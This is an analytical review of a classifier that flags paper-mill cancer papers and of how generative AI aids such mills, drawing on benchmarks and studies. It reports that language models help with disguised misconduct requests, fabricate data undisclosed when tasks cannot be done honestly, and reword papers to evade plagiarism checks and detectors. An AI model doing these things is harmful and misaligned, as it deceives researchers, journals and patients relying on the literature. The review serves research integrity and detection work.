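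The share of flags that are correct also differs between groups of papers. If the external error rates held everywhere, about 98% of the flags on Chinese papers would be correct, but only around half of those on American papers. The American figure is lower because only 2% of those papers are flagged, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. Anyone using a flag to judge a particular manuscript would need to know how often flags are correct for similar manuscripts, and no such figures exist.

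The team left the papers they had used to train and tune the classifier in the collection they screened. These include 1,926 retracted mill papers, but that is less than 1% of the number of flags, so the overlap hardly matters.

### Whether the classifier is biased against Chinese authors

Scancar and colleagues accept that the classifier may still treat Chinese researchers' English as a sign of mill work, even though the controls include Chinese and Taiwanese papers. They give two reasons to worry less about this.

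The classifier missed 433 mill papers across the two validations. Of these, 90% had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the validation papers. The team argues that a classifier biased against Chinese authors would not miss so many of their mill papers.

Critics answer that the 47% is the wrong comparison. Only a mill paper can be a missed mill paper, so the 90% should be set against the Chinese share of the mill papers alone. The study doesn't state that share in its account of the errors, but the published counts are enough to work it out roughly:

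- The two validations contained 3,370 mill papers and 3,375 controls, or 6,745 papers in all. If 47% had Chinese first authors, that is about 3,170 papers.
- Almost all of these must be mill papers, because the controls came mainly from Nordic and Taiwanese institutions and from elite journals with authors from many countries.
- If no controls were Chinese, 94% of the mill papers were. If 100 controls were Chinese, the figure is 91%, and if 200 were, it is 88%.

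Roughly nine in ten of the mill papers were Chinese, as were nine in ten of the missed ones. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as it missed others. If 100 of the controls were Chinese, for example, the miss rates would be 13% for Chinese mill papers and 14% for the rest. The apparent excess exists only because half of the comparison group were controls, few of which were Chinese, so the critics are right and the reassurance does not hold.

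A more basic problem with the argument is that a count of missed mill papers can't measure bias against Chinese authors, which would mean wrongly flagging their genuine papers. The miss rate does show that the classifier hasn't simply learned to recognise Chinese authors, since it would then have missed almost none of their mill papers. It would also flag nearly all Chinese cancer research, rather than 36% of it.

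The team's second reason is that false positives were rare, at 39 out of 3,375 controls. They say they would be concerned if any country were overrepresented among these, but the controls included too few genuine Chinese papers to show whether China was. Of the 2,202 controls chosen for training and internal validation, 101 were Chinese, so a random split would have put about 13 in the internal test. Even if the classifier had flagged none of the 13, the true false-positive rate for such papers could still be as high as 20%. All 101 had appeared in *Cell* and three similar journals, so they poorly represent the work of an ordinary hospital department.

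The team says that 39 false positives were too few to reveal any general pattern. That seems correct, but they were also too few to rule one out.

The Taiwanese papers are a somewhat better test. About 75 of them would have been in the internal validation, making around 88 controls when combined with those from Chinese institutions. The classifier could have wrongly flagged anywhere from none of this group to 14% of it, if all 12 internal false positives came from there. That range doesn't allow for chance. But the Taiwanese papers were among the most cited in their country, so the rate for average papers may be higher.

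The table shows how much this matters by applying different false-positive rates to the 497,672 Chinese papers. It assumes 87% sensitivity throughout.

| False-positive rate for genuine Chinese papers | Estimated share of Chinese papers from mills | Flags on Chinese papers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | 98% |
| 10% | 33% | 81% |
| 20% | 24% | 57% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% |

If the false-positive rate were 20%, well above any rate in the validation tests, about 76,000 honest papers would have been wrongly flagged, but nearly a quarter of Chinese cancer papers would still be mill products. Bias could therefore lower the Chinese figure considerably, but it would have to be severe to explain most of it.

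Scancar and colleagues also argue that their results agree with earlier studies of retractions, which found that most mill papers come from China. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the classifier learned from those same retractions and would probably flag Chinese papers most often whether or not it was right about the unretracted ones. The high rates for Iran, Saudi Arabia and Egypt are more informative, because they suggest that the classifier responds to more than Chinese writing habits. It could still be biased more broadly against authors who write English as a second language, although it rarely flagged the Nordic controls, which mostly come from such authors too.

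The Chinese government has named some of the publishers with a high share of flagged papers as "in conflict with academic rigour". This evidence is more independent because it did not come from the classifier's training data, but it applies to publishers and can't settle whether any one paper came from a paper mill.

Cristina Candal-Pedreira and Alberto Ruano-Ravina call the study "a timely and necessary contribution" in the linked *BMJ* editorial, which Pakenham-Walsh (2026) excerpts in the same journal. Their view that detection on this scale "might be feasible" concerns the method and doesn't depend on the 10% figure being right.

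A better measure of bias would need a large set of ordinary Chinese cancer papers checked by other means, such as examining the original data and images. Around 400 genuine papers would be enough to estimate a false-positive rate near 10% to within three percentage points. Scancar and colleagues suggest verifying a larger and more varied set of Chinese publications in future work. Reviewers could also check a random sample of flagged papers alongside unflagged papers on the same cancers from the same journals and years, without knowing which were flagged. The team has kept the model and its code private to stop mills using them to avoid detection, but researchers can ask Barnett for the list of flagged papers, which is enough to start such an audit.

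## What generative AI does for paper mills

Somebody at a template-based paper mill has to choose the next gene, adapt the text, make up plausible numbers and find or fake the images. Generative models can take over some of this work. Researchers have shown that language models can reword papers well enough to pass standard plagiarism software, and that many models will invent data. There is much less evidence that mills use them in these ways, and very little of it comes from cancer research.

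### Choosing a topic

Mills never lacked topics in cancer research, because they can reuse a template by changing only the gene or tumour type. Public health datasets offer a similar supply of topics. The best-studied example is the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which recruits about 10,000 people every two years. The latest release has over 700 variables, and anyone can download it.

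Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, counted papers that linked one NHANES variable to one health condition, such as vitamin D to depression. Changing the variable or the condition gives another paper. They found an average of four such papers a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

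Many of the links are probably false. If researchers test 100 variables that have nothing to do with depression, about five will appear linked to it by chance at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Suchak and colleagues took 28 papers that each linked a variable to depression and treated them as 28 tests on one dataset. After they corrected for the number of tests, only 13 of the links remained significant.

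The team suspects that AI drove the increase, but the timing only partly fits. The count had already risen about eightfold in 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until the end of November that year. Free software for extracting NHANES data had also existed since at least 2019.

In *Meeting the challenges posed by mass-produced manuscripts and click-data science*, Richardson and Spick (2025) argue that generative AI, open datasets, machine-learning tools and greater computing power have together removed many of the steps that used to limit how fast anyone could produce a manuscript. They call the result "click-data science". Such papers often use real data and appropriate statistical methods but still add misleading results to the literature, so an editor who looks for fabrication may find none. Richardson and Spick advise journals to reject these papers at submission.

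The growth extends beyond NHANES. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, searched for papers that used any of 36 datasets. They excluded five that had too few papers or had opened too recently, and forecast how many papers would use each of the other 31 if the 2014–2022 trend continued. Nine datasets exceeded their forecasts and showed other signs of paper-mill use, such as more uniform titles. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast.

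One of the nine is CDC WONDER, a US government collection of health data. *Drastic changes in collaboration networks and publication patterns*, a January 2026 preprint by Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, found that papers using it rose from 88 in 2021 to 1,223 in 2025. The researchers read a random sample of 40, all of which used the same statistical method and software and had nearly identical limitations sections, although the author lists were completely different. This is strong evidence of a shared template, but the template may not have come from a mill. The researchers suggest that another possible source is training courses that end with each group of students publishing a paper from a template.

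### Writing the manuscript

Barnett, one of the 2026 classifier's developers, says in *Fake papers, flawed research and AI* (Kovac, 2026) that he and a colleague used AI to write a paper in half an hour with a couple of prompts, and that it would be "good enough to get published". This is his own judgement rather than a journal's, and he did not say what kind of paper it was. An analysis of public data would be easier to produce this way than a laboratory study with images.

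Even so, half an hour is very little work for a product that can sell for hundreds of dollars per author. Generative AI also removes the main reason to use a template, which was to avoid writing each manuscript from scratch.

### Rewording published papers

A mill can also use a language model to reword an existing paper. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether duplicate studies were becoming more common and whether AI rewriting could get past plagiarism checks.

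For the first question, they searched PubMed for NHANES papers published between January 2021 and July 2025. They listed 217 exposures, such as diet scores and vitamin levels, and 162 health outcomes, then used software to find titles that paired an exposure with an outcome, which gave 3,465 papers. They counted papers as redundant if they examined the same exposure and outcome in the same national population, with only minor differences, such as in survey years or age limits. They did not count studies of narrower groups, such as cancer survivors, as redundant.

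The team found 411 redundant papers, or 12% of the 3,465, covering 156 pairs of exposure and outcome. Three pairs had six papers each, and the six on chronic kidney disease and the "oxidative balance score" all appeared in one year. The number of redundant papers rose from 3 in 2021 to 12 in 2022 and 198 in 2024. From 2022 to 2024 it rose 17-fold, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Journals often failed to notice duplicates of their own papers. In 67 cases a journal published the same pairing more than once, and 29 of these were in *Frontiers in Nutrition*.

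Duplicates can also crowd out better research. Three of the papers reported that low vitamin D was associated with depression. A more careful analysis of NHANES data had found that the link disappeared after accounting for diet quality and access to food. The three simpler papers had 30 citations between them, and the careful one had two.

Maupin and colleagues think that mills are selling the same study to different buyers and see "no other plausible explanation" for the surge, but coincidence could explain much of it. The 217 exposures and 162 outcomes make 35,154 possible pairs. If each of 3,465 papers had used a pair picked at random, about 325 would have shared a pair with at least one other. Real authors favor popular topics, which would raise that number. The duplicates are good evidence that many people are mass-producing papers from the same list of variables, but weaker evidence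 that one mill wrote both copies.

The researchers accept that they cannot tell mills from newcomers who use AI to publish outside their expertise. They also did not test the 411 papers for AI-written text, so the link to AI depends on the timing.

To answer the second question, three of the researchers used language models to reword published NHANES papers and alter their numbers. They checked the results with iThenticate, software that many publishers use to find text matching earlier publications. According to Springer Nature's guidance, a match of 1% to 5% with any single source is generally not a sign of plagiarism, so the team treated anything above 5% as a warning.

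| Topic of the reworded paper | Model | Total matching text | Largest match with one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-health score and gum disease | ChatGPT 5 | 26% | 5% |
| Body shape and infertility | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 4% |
| Oxidative balance score and kidney disease | ChatGPT 4o | 14% | 2% |

None of the three papers crossed the threshold. Each took around two hours, and the researchers had to correct errors by hand because no model produced a clean manuscript. They tested only these three papers, did not compare them with human rewriting, and do not claim that a careful editor or reviewer would have accepted them. Still, the result is easy to believe, because plagiarism software looks for matching words and a language model can change nearly all the wording while keeping the study the same.

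In *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, journal editor Hong (2025) describes more than 20 submissions that seemed to be AI rewrites of published studies, with closely matching methods, figures and tables. Their iThenticate similarity scores were only 2–5%, compared with 10–15% for a typical genuine manuscript.

Ordinary mills probably did not produce these submissions, because a mill's customer needs a paper under their own name. In nearly every case there was one author, or two at most, and Hong could not find any such person at the university listed. Hong suspects somebody was testing an AI program on journals, but has no proof.

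### Inventing data

Language models can produce convincing fake data. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers used one to create a fake clinical-trial dataset that supported a false conclusion. But companies train their models to refuse some dishonest requests, so several teams have tested how often the models refuse.

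*SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) is the broadest test. It tested 16 models, released between 2024 and March 2026, on requests drawn from 270 research scenarios. The requests covered ten areas of research ethics, including fabrication, plagiarism and peer review. Each scenario had four dishonest versions, from blatant to well disguised, and one honest version. Another language model judged the answers, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human judges.

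| How the request presented the misconduct | Refused, all fields | Refused, biomedical requests |
|---|---|---|
| Most openly | 79.4% | 82.1% |
| Openly | 55.5% | 58.8% |
| Covertly | 45.4% | 48.5% |
| Most covertly | 28.3% | 32.1% |

The models were slightly stricter about biomedical requests than about others. They were more lenient about fabrication than about the treatment of human and animal subjects. Newer models usually refused more often than older ones from the same company.

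In November 2026, Meguimtsop and Acuna investigated why models help with misconduct. They asked eight models whether each request involved misconduct, and separately gave them the request to carry out. The models identified 91% of the most covert requests as misconduct but refused only 33% of them. The 91% overstates their ability to recognise misconduct a little, because they also labelled about a quarter of the honest requests as misconduct. But a failure to recognise fraud can't explain most of the help they gave.

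Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had recognised as misconduct, while GPT-4o, a model from 2024, helped with 72.5%. When the researchers gave the models a standing instruction to assess each request before answering, refusals of dishonest requests rose from 58% to 87%. A standing reminder of research ethics raised them to 86%. Wrongful refusals of honest requests also rose, from 2% to 6% with the instruction to assess requests and to 4% with the ethics reminder.

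Models sometimes invent data without being told to. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) gave seven models research tasks that they could not complete honestly. When the necessary data were missing, all seven made up data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and differed only in whether they disclosed it. Removing the pressure to finish the task cut undisclosed fabrication from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models made up data just as often. A careless researcher could therefore end up with fabricated results without intending fraud.

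Models also refuse less when users persist. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models by Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher working in a personal capacity, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once, but in longer exchanges every model gave at least some help. Anthropic's Claude models were the most resistant. That ranking calls for some caution because Alemi works at Anthropic, but Meguimtsop and Acuna, who are at the University of Colorado, also found that a Claude model helped least.

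These refusals probably do little to stop a mill. It can choose the most compliant model, so the average refusal rate matters less than the lowest. Some models are also free to download, and a mill that runs its own copy can set the model's standing instructions. Much of the work doesn't require a dishonest request. Drafting an abstract from a table of results is a normal task, and a model cannot check whether anyone did the experiments. The newest models in these tests date from early 2026. Later ones may refuse more often, but people could still use the older ones they have already downloaded.

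Fake data can also spread without language models. Barnett told Kovac about three dubious datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing website, that researchers had used in 135 published papers. He blamed journals and researchers who don't ask where data come from.

### Making images

Laboratory cancer papers usually need images, such as microscope pictures of cells and Western blots, which show proteins as dark bands. Paper mills were already faking these images before generative AI. In *A new chapter for a better Bioscience Reports* (2021), the journal's editors described fraudulent submissions with invented images, and others that repeated blots or cell pictures across different papers. One set of papers became known as the work of the "tadpole paper mill" because the bands on its blots looked like tadpoles. Reusing images takes little work, but anyone who sees both copies can expose the fraud.

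A newly generated image has no earlier copy to match. According to BiteSize Bio, a training site for laboratory scientists, it also lacks the repeated blocks of pixels and copying marks that investigators look for in edited pictures. In October 2025, Retraction Watch's weekly list of articles included one whose headline called AI-made microscopy images "indistinguishable from the real thing" (Retraction Watch, 2025). Images that realistic would be very useful to a mill, but this is not evidence that mills have adopted them.

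The confirmed cases are little help in judging how common such images are. In 2024 a *Frontiers* journal published, and then retracted, a paper with an absurd AI-generated drawing of a rat's anatomy. The image-integrity specialist Elisabeth Bik responded that more realistic AI figures had "likely already infiltrated the scientific literature", according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. Her suspicion is reasonable, since the journal had published an obvious fake.

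The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a case study in 2026 because of an image altered with AI, according to Retraction Watch's *NEJM retracts case study for AI-manipulated imagery*. The authors said the change had not affected any clinical findings and that they still had the originals. Neither case involved a known mill or a laboratory study of cancer. Convincing fakes would be missing from any list of confirmed cases, so a short list is weak evidence that they are rare.

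### Adding references

A language model can supply a reference list along with the text, but some of the references may not exist. The preprint server arXiv bans authors for a year if they leave clear signs of unchecked AI output, 404 Media reported in May 2026. These signs include invented references and a note from the model that the figures in a table are placeholders for real results. The physicist Susan Scott, who edits *Classical and Quantum Gravity*, told Kovac that her journal checks whether references include recent work, because language models often omit the latest studies.

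References are also part of what a mill sells, because they give past customers citations. Invented references can't do this, so a mill has a commercial reason to replace a model's invented references with real ones, even if they have little to do with the subject. Hong found unrelated references in the suspected AI rewrites, but those papers had no identifiable customers, so carelessness is a more likely explanation than citation selling.

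### Evidence from commercial sellers

The most direct evidence that businesses use AI to write papers for sale comes from China, where the state broadcaster exposed several companies in October 2025. OECD's *AI-Driven Mass Production of Fake Academic Papers Exposed in China* (2025) collects the news coverage. According to the headlines, one ghostwriter used AI to produce 30 papers a day, or 30 a week in other versions, and one online shop supplied 40,000 papers a year. According to another headline, sellers quoted customers more than 10,000 yuan for work that ghostwriters' groups listed at around 100 yuan.

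The headlines conflict, so the output figures are unreliable, but the basic finding that companies sell AI-written papers seems sound. The customers included students who wanted to submit the papers as their own work. Coursework doesn't have to pass peer review, so the exposé does not show that these companies can get fake cancer studies into journals.

### How far this applies to laboratory cancer research

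The findings on rewording should carry over well to laboratory papers, because plagiarism software treats a paper about microRNAs the same way as one about vitamin D. But a laboratory paper's images and reagent sequences stay the same when a model rewrites the text, so a mill would also have to replace those or risk a match.

AI probably helps mills less with inventing data, since the numbers in single-gene studies were already easy to make up. Cancer mills may gain most from using AI to make images, because repeated images are one of the main ways their papers get caught. However, the evidence that mills actually use AI is weakest for images.

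The growth in papers based on public datasets applies least to cancer research. Spick and colleagues included four major cancer resources among their 36 datasets, and none showed a surge in papers. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* (2025) contrasts faked cell-biology data with public datasets, which give a paper "instant credibility" because the data are real and widely respected.

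| Dataset or search term | Papers in 2025 as a multiple of 2022 |
|---|---|
| CDC WONDER (US health data) | 17.4 |
| FAERS (reports of drug side effects) | 5.6 |
| NHANES | 2.4 |
| "Genomics" (comparison term) | 1.4 |
| SEER (US cancer registries) | 1.1 |
| TCGA (tumour genomes) | 0.8 |
| CCLE (cancer cell lines) | 0.6 |
| ICGC (tumour genomes) | 0.5 |

Mills may still be using cancer data. Spick and colleagues looked for departures from the trend up to 2022, so their method could miss a dataset that mills were already using heavily by then. In 2021, the editors of *Bioscience Reports* complained about mill papers that used public datasets to study cancer biomarkers, the molecules that doctors measure to detect or track a tumour.

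Mass-produced papers based on CDC WONDER data have also appeared in cancer journals. *Clinical Lymphoma, Myeloma and Leukemia* published no papers using this database before 2023 and at least 20 between then and the end of 2025, though some of these may be conference abstracts. The papers study death rates rather than cells or genes. The 2026 classifier rarely flags epidemiology papers, so it would probably not flag most of these, even if they came from a mill.

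## Whether the classifier can catch papers written by language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of the 2026 classifier on papers written by a language model. Its 87% sensitivity was measured on mill papers that mostly predate ChatGPT. It would probably catch a smaller share of generated papers, but the evidence so far can't show how much smaller.

### What the published error rates cover

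Distribution shift is a difference between a classifier's training text and the text it later meets. With a fixed threshold, it can change each of the classifier's error rates separately:

- Sensitivity depends on how mills write. If they change their style, the classifier may flag more or fewer of their papers.
- Specificity depends on how honest researchers write, and that is changing too, because many of them now use language models to polish their English. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, cite an estimate that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 contain text that a language model modified.
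- The positive predictive value depends on both of these and on how common mill papers are.

Neither of the classifier's validation tests measured how it performs on newer writing. Scancar and colleagues divided their labelled papers at random rather than by date, so the internal test papers came from the same years as the training papers. The retracted mill papers date from 2007 to 2024, with a peak in 2022. The external test papers date from 2010 to 2024 but peak in 2019 and 2020, so they tend to be older than the training papers. Authors must have written many of the papers from early 2023 before ChatGPT's release. The team's later study of 20 high-impact journals covered 2012 to 2023, according to 许, so it adds little about newer papers.

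The classifier's poorer results on older papers suggest that a paper's date matters. Even if every 2014 paper in the two validations had come from a mill, the classifier would have missed about a quarter of them, twice its overall miss rate. Some were presumably controls, so the true miss rate was probably higher. The classifier missed only about 50 of these papers, and many could have come from a single mill with an unusual style. Still, it can do much worse near the edge of its training period, even without any generated text.

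Other kinds of language model also get worse with time. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one updated monthly, and the gap between them widened over the years. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that models predict text less well the further its date is from that of their training text. It suggests that recent evaluations may be a better guide to near-future performance than older ones. By that standard, a test set that peaks in 2019 and 2020 is a poor guide to manuscripts journals receive in 2026.

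### How rewording lowers a score

Because a paper's score is the average of its sentence scores, a mill can disguise a paper by making most of its sentences somewhat less typical, even if it disguises none of them completely. The table shows an invented abstract, with invented scores, before and after a language model rewords it.

| Stock wording | Score | Reworded version | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
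| miR-B slows the growth of bone cancer cells by targeting gene 2. | 0.95 | Without miR-B, gene 2 goes unchecked and bone cancer cells multiply. | 0.60 |
| The role of miR-B in bone cancer remains unclear. | 0.90 | Why some bone tumours contain so little miR-B has puzzled researchers. | 0.35 |
| The level of miR-B was lower in the tumours. | 0.80 | Tumours held about half as much miR-B as the bone around them. | 0.55 |
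| Raising the level of miR-B slowed cell growth. | 0.92 | Cells with extra miR-B divided less often over four days. | 0.50 |
| Further tests showed that miR-B binds to gene 2. | 0.88 | Binding tests placed gene 2 directly under its control. | 0.65 |
| miR-B may offer a new target for treating bone cancer. | 0.90 | Animal studies could show whether restoring it would help patients. | 0.30 |
| **Average** | **0.89** | **Average** | **0.49** |

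At the threshold of 0.70 from the earlier example, the classifier would flag the first version but not the second. Both describe the same experiments, which nobody carried out. The language model also added two details, "about half" and "four days", which are easy to invent and make the text more specific.

How far real scores would fall depends on what the classifier responds to. Rewording should lower the scores a lot if the classifier relies on stock phrases. If it relies mainly on subject matter, a reworded abstract might still get a high score because it is still about a microRNA, a gene and a tumour. If every reworded sentence scored 0.75, for example, the classifier would still flag the paper. But it would then also give high scores to genuine papers on the same molecules, which would be a serious problem with false positives.

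The choice of control papers could make papers written by language models even harder to catch. Many of the controls came from elite journals, whose prose is usually fluent, while earlier studies cited by Scancar and colleagues describe mill papers as often generic and poorly written. If the classifier learned to treat clumsy English as a sign of a mill, a language model would remove that sign. This is speculation, because nobody can say which features the classifier uses, but the rewording test described at the end of this section could check it.

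### Why generated papers might still look alike

Language models have distinctive writing habits. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) found that "beyond" and "via" have become more common in the titles of papers on a preprint server, while "the" and "of" have become less common in abstracts. They attribute these changes to language models. They also found that it is hard for classifiers to identify which model wrote a text, because the models write so similarly.

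That similarity could help a detector. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one on abstracts that a November 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had rewritten, and it caught 99.5% of abstracts rewritten by Meta's Llama 3.3. A detector may therefore not need examples from every model a mill might use, provided the models are from about the same time.

Mills may also reuse prompts as they once reused templates. A mill could give a language model the same instructions for every customer, such as "write an abstract on this microRNA in this cancer, and end with its promise as a treatment". The sentences would differ from paper to paper, but the structure and claims would often match. No study has yet documented a mill working this way, but it would be a natural way to produce many papers cheaply, and most buyers would have no reason to object.

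The preprint *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* offers some indirect support. It examined 2,478 papers about medical AI from 2018 to 2025. Those that journals had retracted for AI-generated content contained twice as much boilerplate as papers retracted for other reasons. But journals are most likely to notice generated text when authors have been careless with it, so the retracted papers may be more formulaic than generated papers that went undetected.

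A model trained on machine-written papers can learn to recognise them. Bless and colleagues trained separate classifiers on papers retracted as paper-mill products and on papers retracted for randomly generated content, and both reached an F1 score of 93 out of 100. Retraction Watch's label for randomly generated content doesn't identify the software used, and older programs that strung together nonsense probably produced some of the papers with that label. Fluent text from a modern language model may be harder to recognise.

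A retrained version of the 2026 classifier could probably learn both the old templates and the newer patterns in AI-written text. Its controls would need to include honest papers polished by a language model, so that it could learn to distinguish them from mill papers. It might also need to analyze whole abstracts. The present version scores each sentence separately and can't detect when two abstracts make the same points in the same order, which may be the main similarity between papers generated from one prompt.

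### The levelling-off after 2022

The only published trend that might show an effect of AI is the yearly number of flagged papers. It grew roughly exponentially from 1999 to 2022 (R² = 0.92, where 1 is a perfect fit), then dipped slightly in 2023 and 2024.

The long rise in flagged papers came before ChatGPT, which appeared a month before the end of the peak year. The number of flags stopped growing just as chatbots became widely available, so the study can't be used as evidence that chatbots caused the increase. Some press coverage gets this timing wrong, including Future Campus' *Paper Mills Blight Cancer Research*, which describes the rate of flagged papers as "rising massively since the arrival of easily-accessible Large Language Models".

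Scancar and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the levelling-off: publishers and researchers fought back, mills switched to new templates after the rise of AI, or PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers.

Late listing is the easiest explanation to check. The team downloaded PubMed in March 2025, so some papers from late 2024 were probably missing. Papers from 2023 had had more than a year to appear, so late listing is a weaker explanation for the first year of the dip. Missing papers should also lower the number of papers flagged but not the share, unless journals that publish many mill papers are slower to reach PubMed.

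Action against paper mills fits the timing better, since most of Hindawi's mass retractions came in 2023. Hindawi papers were also the main reason Wiley was the most common publisher in the training data. The classifier may therefore be especially good at flagging the kind of paper Hindawi published. If so, flags would fall when Hindawi's journals closed or stopped accepting such papers.

A switch to AI probably explains little of the dip in 2023. A mill that began using ChatGPT that January still had to sell the manuscript and get it through peer review, so many of the resulting papers would have appeared late in the year or in 2024. AI is a more plausible explanation for 2024. A change in research topics could also play a part, since both mills and honest researchers may have moved on from the subjects that dominate the training papers.

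A fall in flags doesn't show that mills published fewer papers. In the table's invented example, two different causes produce the same small fall. The example assumes that the classifier catches 87% of template papers but only 20% of AI-written ones, and it leaves out false flags.

| | 2022 | 2024, if mills are shrinking | 2024, if mills are turning to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template papers | 25,000 | 24,600 | 20,000 |
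| AI-written papers | 0 | 0 | 20,000 |
| All mill papers | 25,000 | 24,600 | 40,000 |
| Mill papers flagged | 21,750 | 21,400 | 21,400 |

In the last column, mills publish 60% more papers than in 2022, but the number of flags falls by about 2%. The counts alone cannot distinguish between the two situations. Other data could:

| Explanation | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Late listing in PubMed | A new download adds papers from 2023 and 2024, and the dip shrinks or disappears. |
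| Action against mills | Flags fall mostly at publishers that tightened their checks. Searches for faked images or wrong reagents also find fewer suspect papers. |
| New AI-era writing | Searches for faked images or wrong reagents find as many suspect papers as before, but the classifier flags fewer of them. |

Downloading the PubMed records would be simple, since they are free and should now be nearly complete for both years. Searching for faked images and wrong reagents takes more work, and could miss some mill papers that use AI-made images.

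Invented references are another sign that doesn't depend on how an abstract reads. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. This is good evidence that more authors are using AI without checking its output. It is weaker evidence of mill activity, because careless honest authors also produce invented references. The two higher figures come from after 2024, the last year the 2026 classifier covered, so they can't help explain the dip.

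### Tests on later or generated papers

Several other studies have trained classifiers to recognise retracted papers, and some include papers published after ChatGPT's release. But developers can only show that a classifier works on new writing by testing it on papers newer than its training papers, or separately on generated text. None of the studies below reports either test.

In the most recent study, *Retractions Revisited*, Markowitz (2026) compared the full text of 800 papers retracted for fraud with 800 others from the same journals and years, almost all also matched by topic. Methods that used the papers' wording identified the fraudulent ones with 60.7% to 75.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The fraudulent papers contained fewer adjectives, which Markowitz interprets as a lack of detail. The differences in style were largely consistent from 2013 to 2025.

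This consistency is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some signs of fraud may persist when writing tools change. However, the study covers all kinds of fraud, not only paper mills. It also probably includes few papers from 2024 and 2025, since journals have had little time to retract them.

| Study | Papers | How the test papers differed from the training papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
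| Fletcher and Stevenson | 2000–2020, all fields | Random split | 68% accuracy |
| Bless and colleagues | Mill retractions, all fields | Random split, with controls from the same years and fields | F1 of 93 |
| Chen and colleagues | 2000–2025, biomedical | Random split, plus four cancers absent from training | Average F1 of 76 |
| *Detecting Fraud-Associated Characteristics in the Medical AI Literature* | 2018–2025, medical AI | Five-fold cross-validation | AUC of 0.92 |
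| Markowitz | 2013–2025, biomedical | Ten-fold cross-validation | 61–76% accuracy |

These results aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different measures and controls. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen retracted paper higher than a randomly chosen one that wasn't retracted. Cross-validation repeatedly trains a model on most of the papers and tests it on the rest, until each paper has been tested once.

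Fletcher and Stevenson stopped their analysis at 2020 partly because text-generating tools became more common afterwards. They warn that models trained on past data will lag behind new methods of misconduct.

Chen and colleagues tested one kind of distribution shift by keeping four cancers out of training. Their system had an F1 score between 76 and 82 on these cancers, compared with 69 on its general test set, so a new subject need not harm a classifier. The scores were higher partly because the cancer sets contained a larger share of retracted papers, which tends to raise F1. However, papers on a new cancer may still use phrases found in the training data, whereas a language model can change those phrases.

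The closest comparison is a study of detectors with a different purpose, in which Nakajima and Mizuno examined whether a detector of AI-written text keeps working as new models come out. They took 4,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018 and had 23 versions of language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite them. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then wrote a new abstract from them. The researchers trained detectors based on RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written abstracts.

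| Training examples | Rewritten abstracts caught |
|---|---|
| The version under test | 99.9% (median) |
| The version under test and the company's earlier ones | 99.3% (median) |
| Earlier versions only, for 18 of 20 new versions | 95.4% (median) |
| Earlier versions only, for GPT-5 | 26.6% |
| Earlier versions only, for Meta's Muse-Glimmer | 3.8% |

The detectors worked on most new versions but failed suddenly on two, rather than declining steadily with age. The vocabulary of those two differed most from that of their closest predecessors. Across all pairs of versions, a detector trained on one version caught fewer rewrites from the other when the two versions' word frequencies differed more (rank correlation −0.85).

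Nakajima and Mizuno's detectors and the 2026 classifier are fine-tuned models of the same family, and both classify abstracts by their text. But the detectors checked for signs of a language model's wording, while the 2026 classifier checks for similarity to retracted mill papers and may also respond to their subjects, which rewording leaves unchanged. The 3.8% figure therefore does not predict how the 2026 classifier would perform. It does show that such a model can reach 99% in one test and then fail almost completely on abstracts that make the same points in different words.

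### Why retraining comes late

Scancar and colleagues say that they could keep improving the classifier by adding newly confirmed mill papers to its training set, but confirmation takes time. After a mill adopts a new style, a journal has to publish the papers, somebody has to notice a problem, and the journal has to investigate and retract them. Retraction Watch then has to record a paper mill as the reason for the retraction before the team can use the papers for training.

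In Bless and colleagues' data, the median time from publication to retraction was 475 days, and a fifth of retracted papers took more than 3.6 years. Fletcher and Stevenson cite a median of 1.8 years. By Bless and colleagues' figures, half of the retractions of papers published in July 2024 would have happened by about October 2025, but a fifth would still be outstanding in early 2028. Both sources probably underestimate the delay, because they leave out papers that journals have yet to retract.

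The 2026 classifier had little chance to learn from AI-era papers. When the team used the Retraction Watch database in June 2025, only papers published before about March 2024 had been out for 475 days, the median time to retraction. Retraining the classifier now would add many more examples from 2023 to 2025, so its weakness may be partly temporary. But a mill can change its prompt in minutes or switch to a new language model on the day of its release, and retractions of the resulting papers would again arrive a year or more later.

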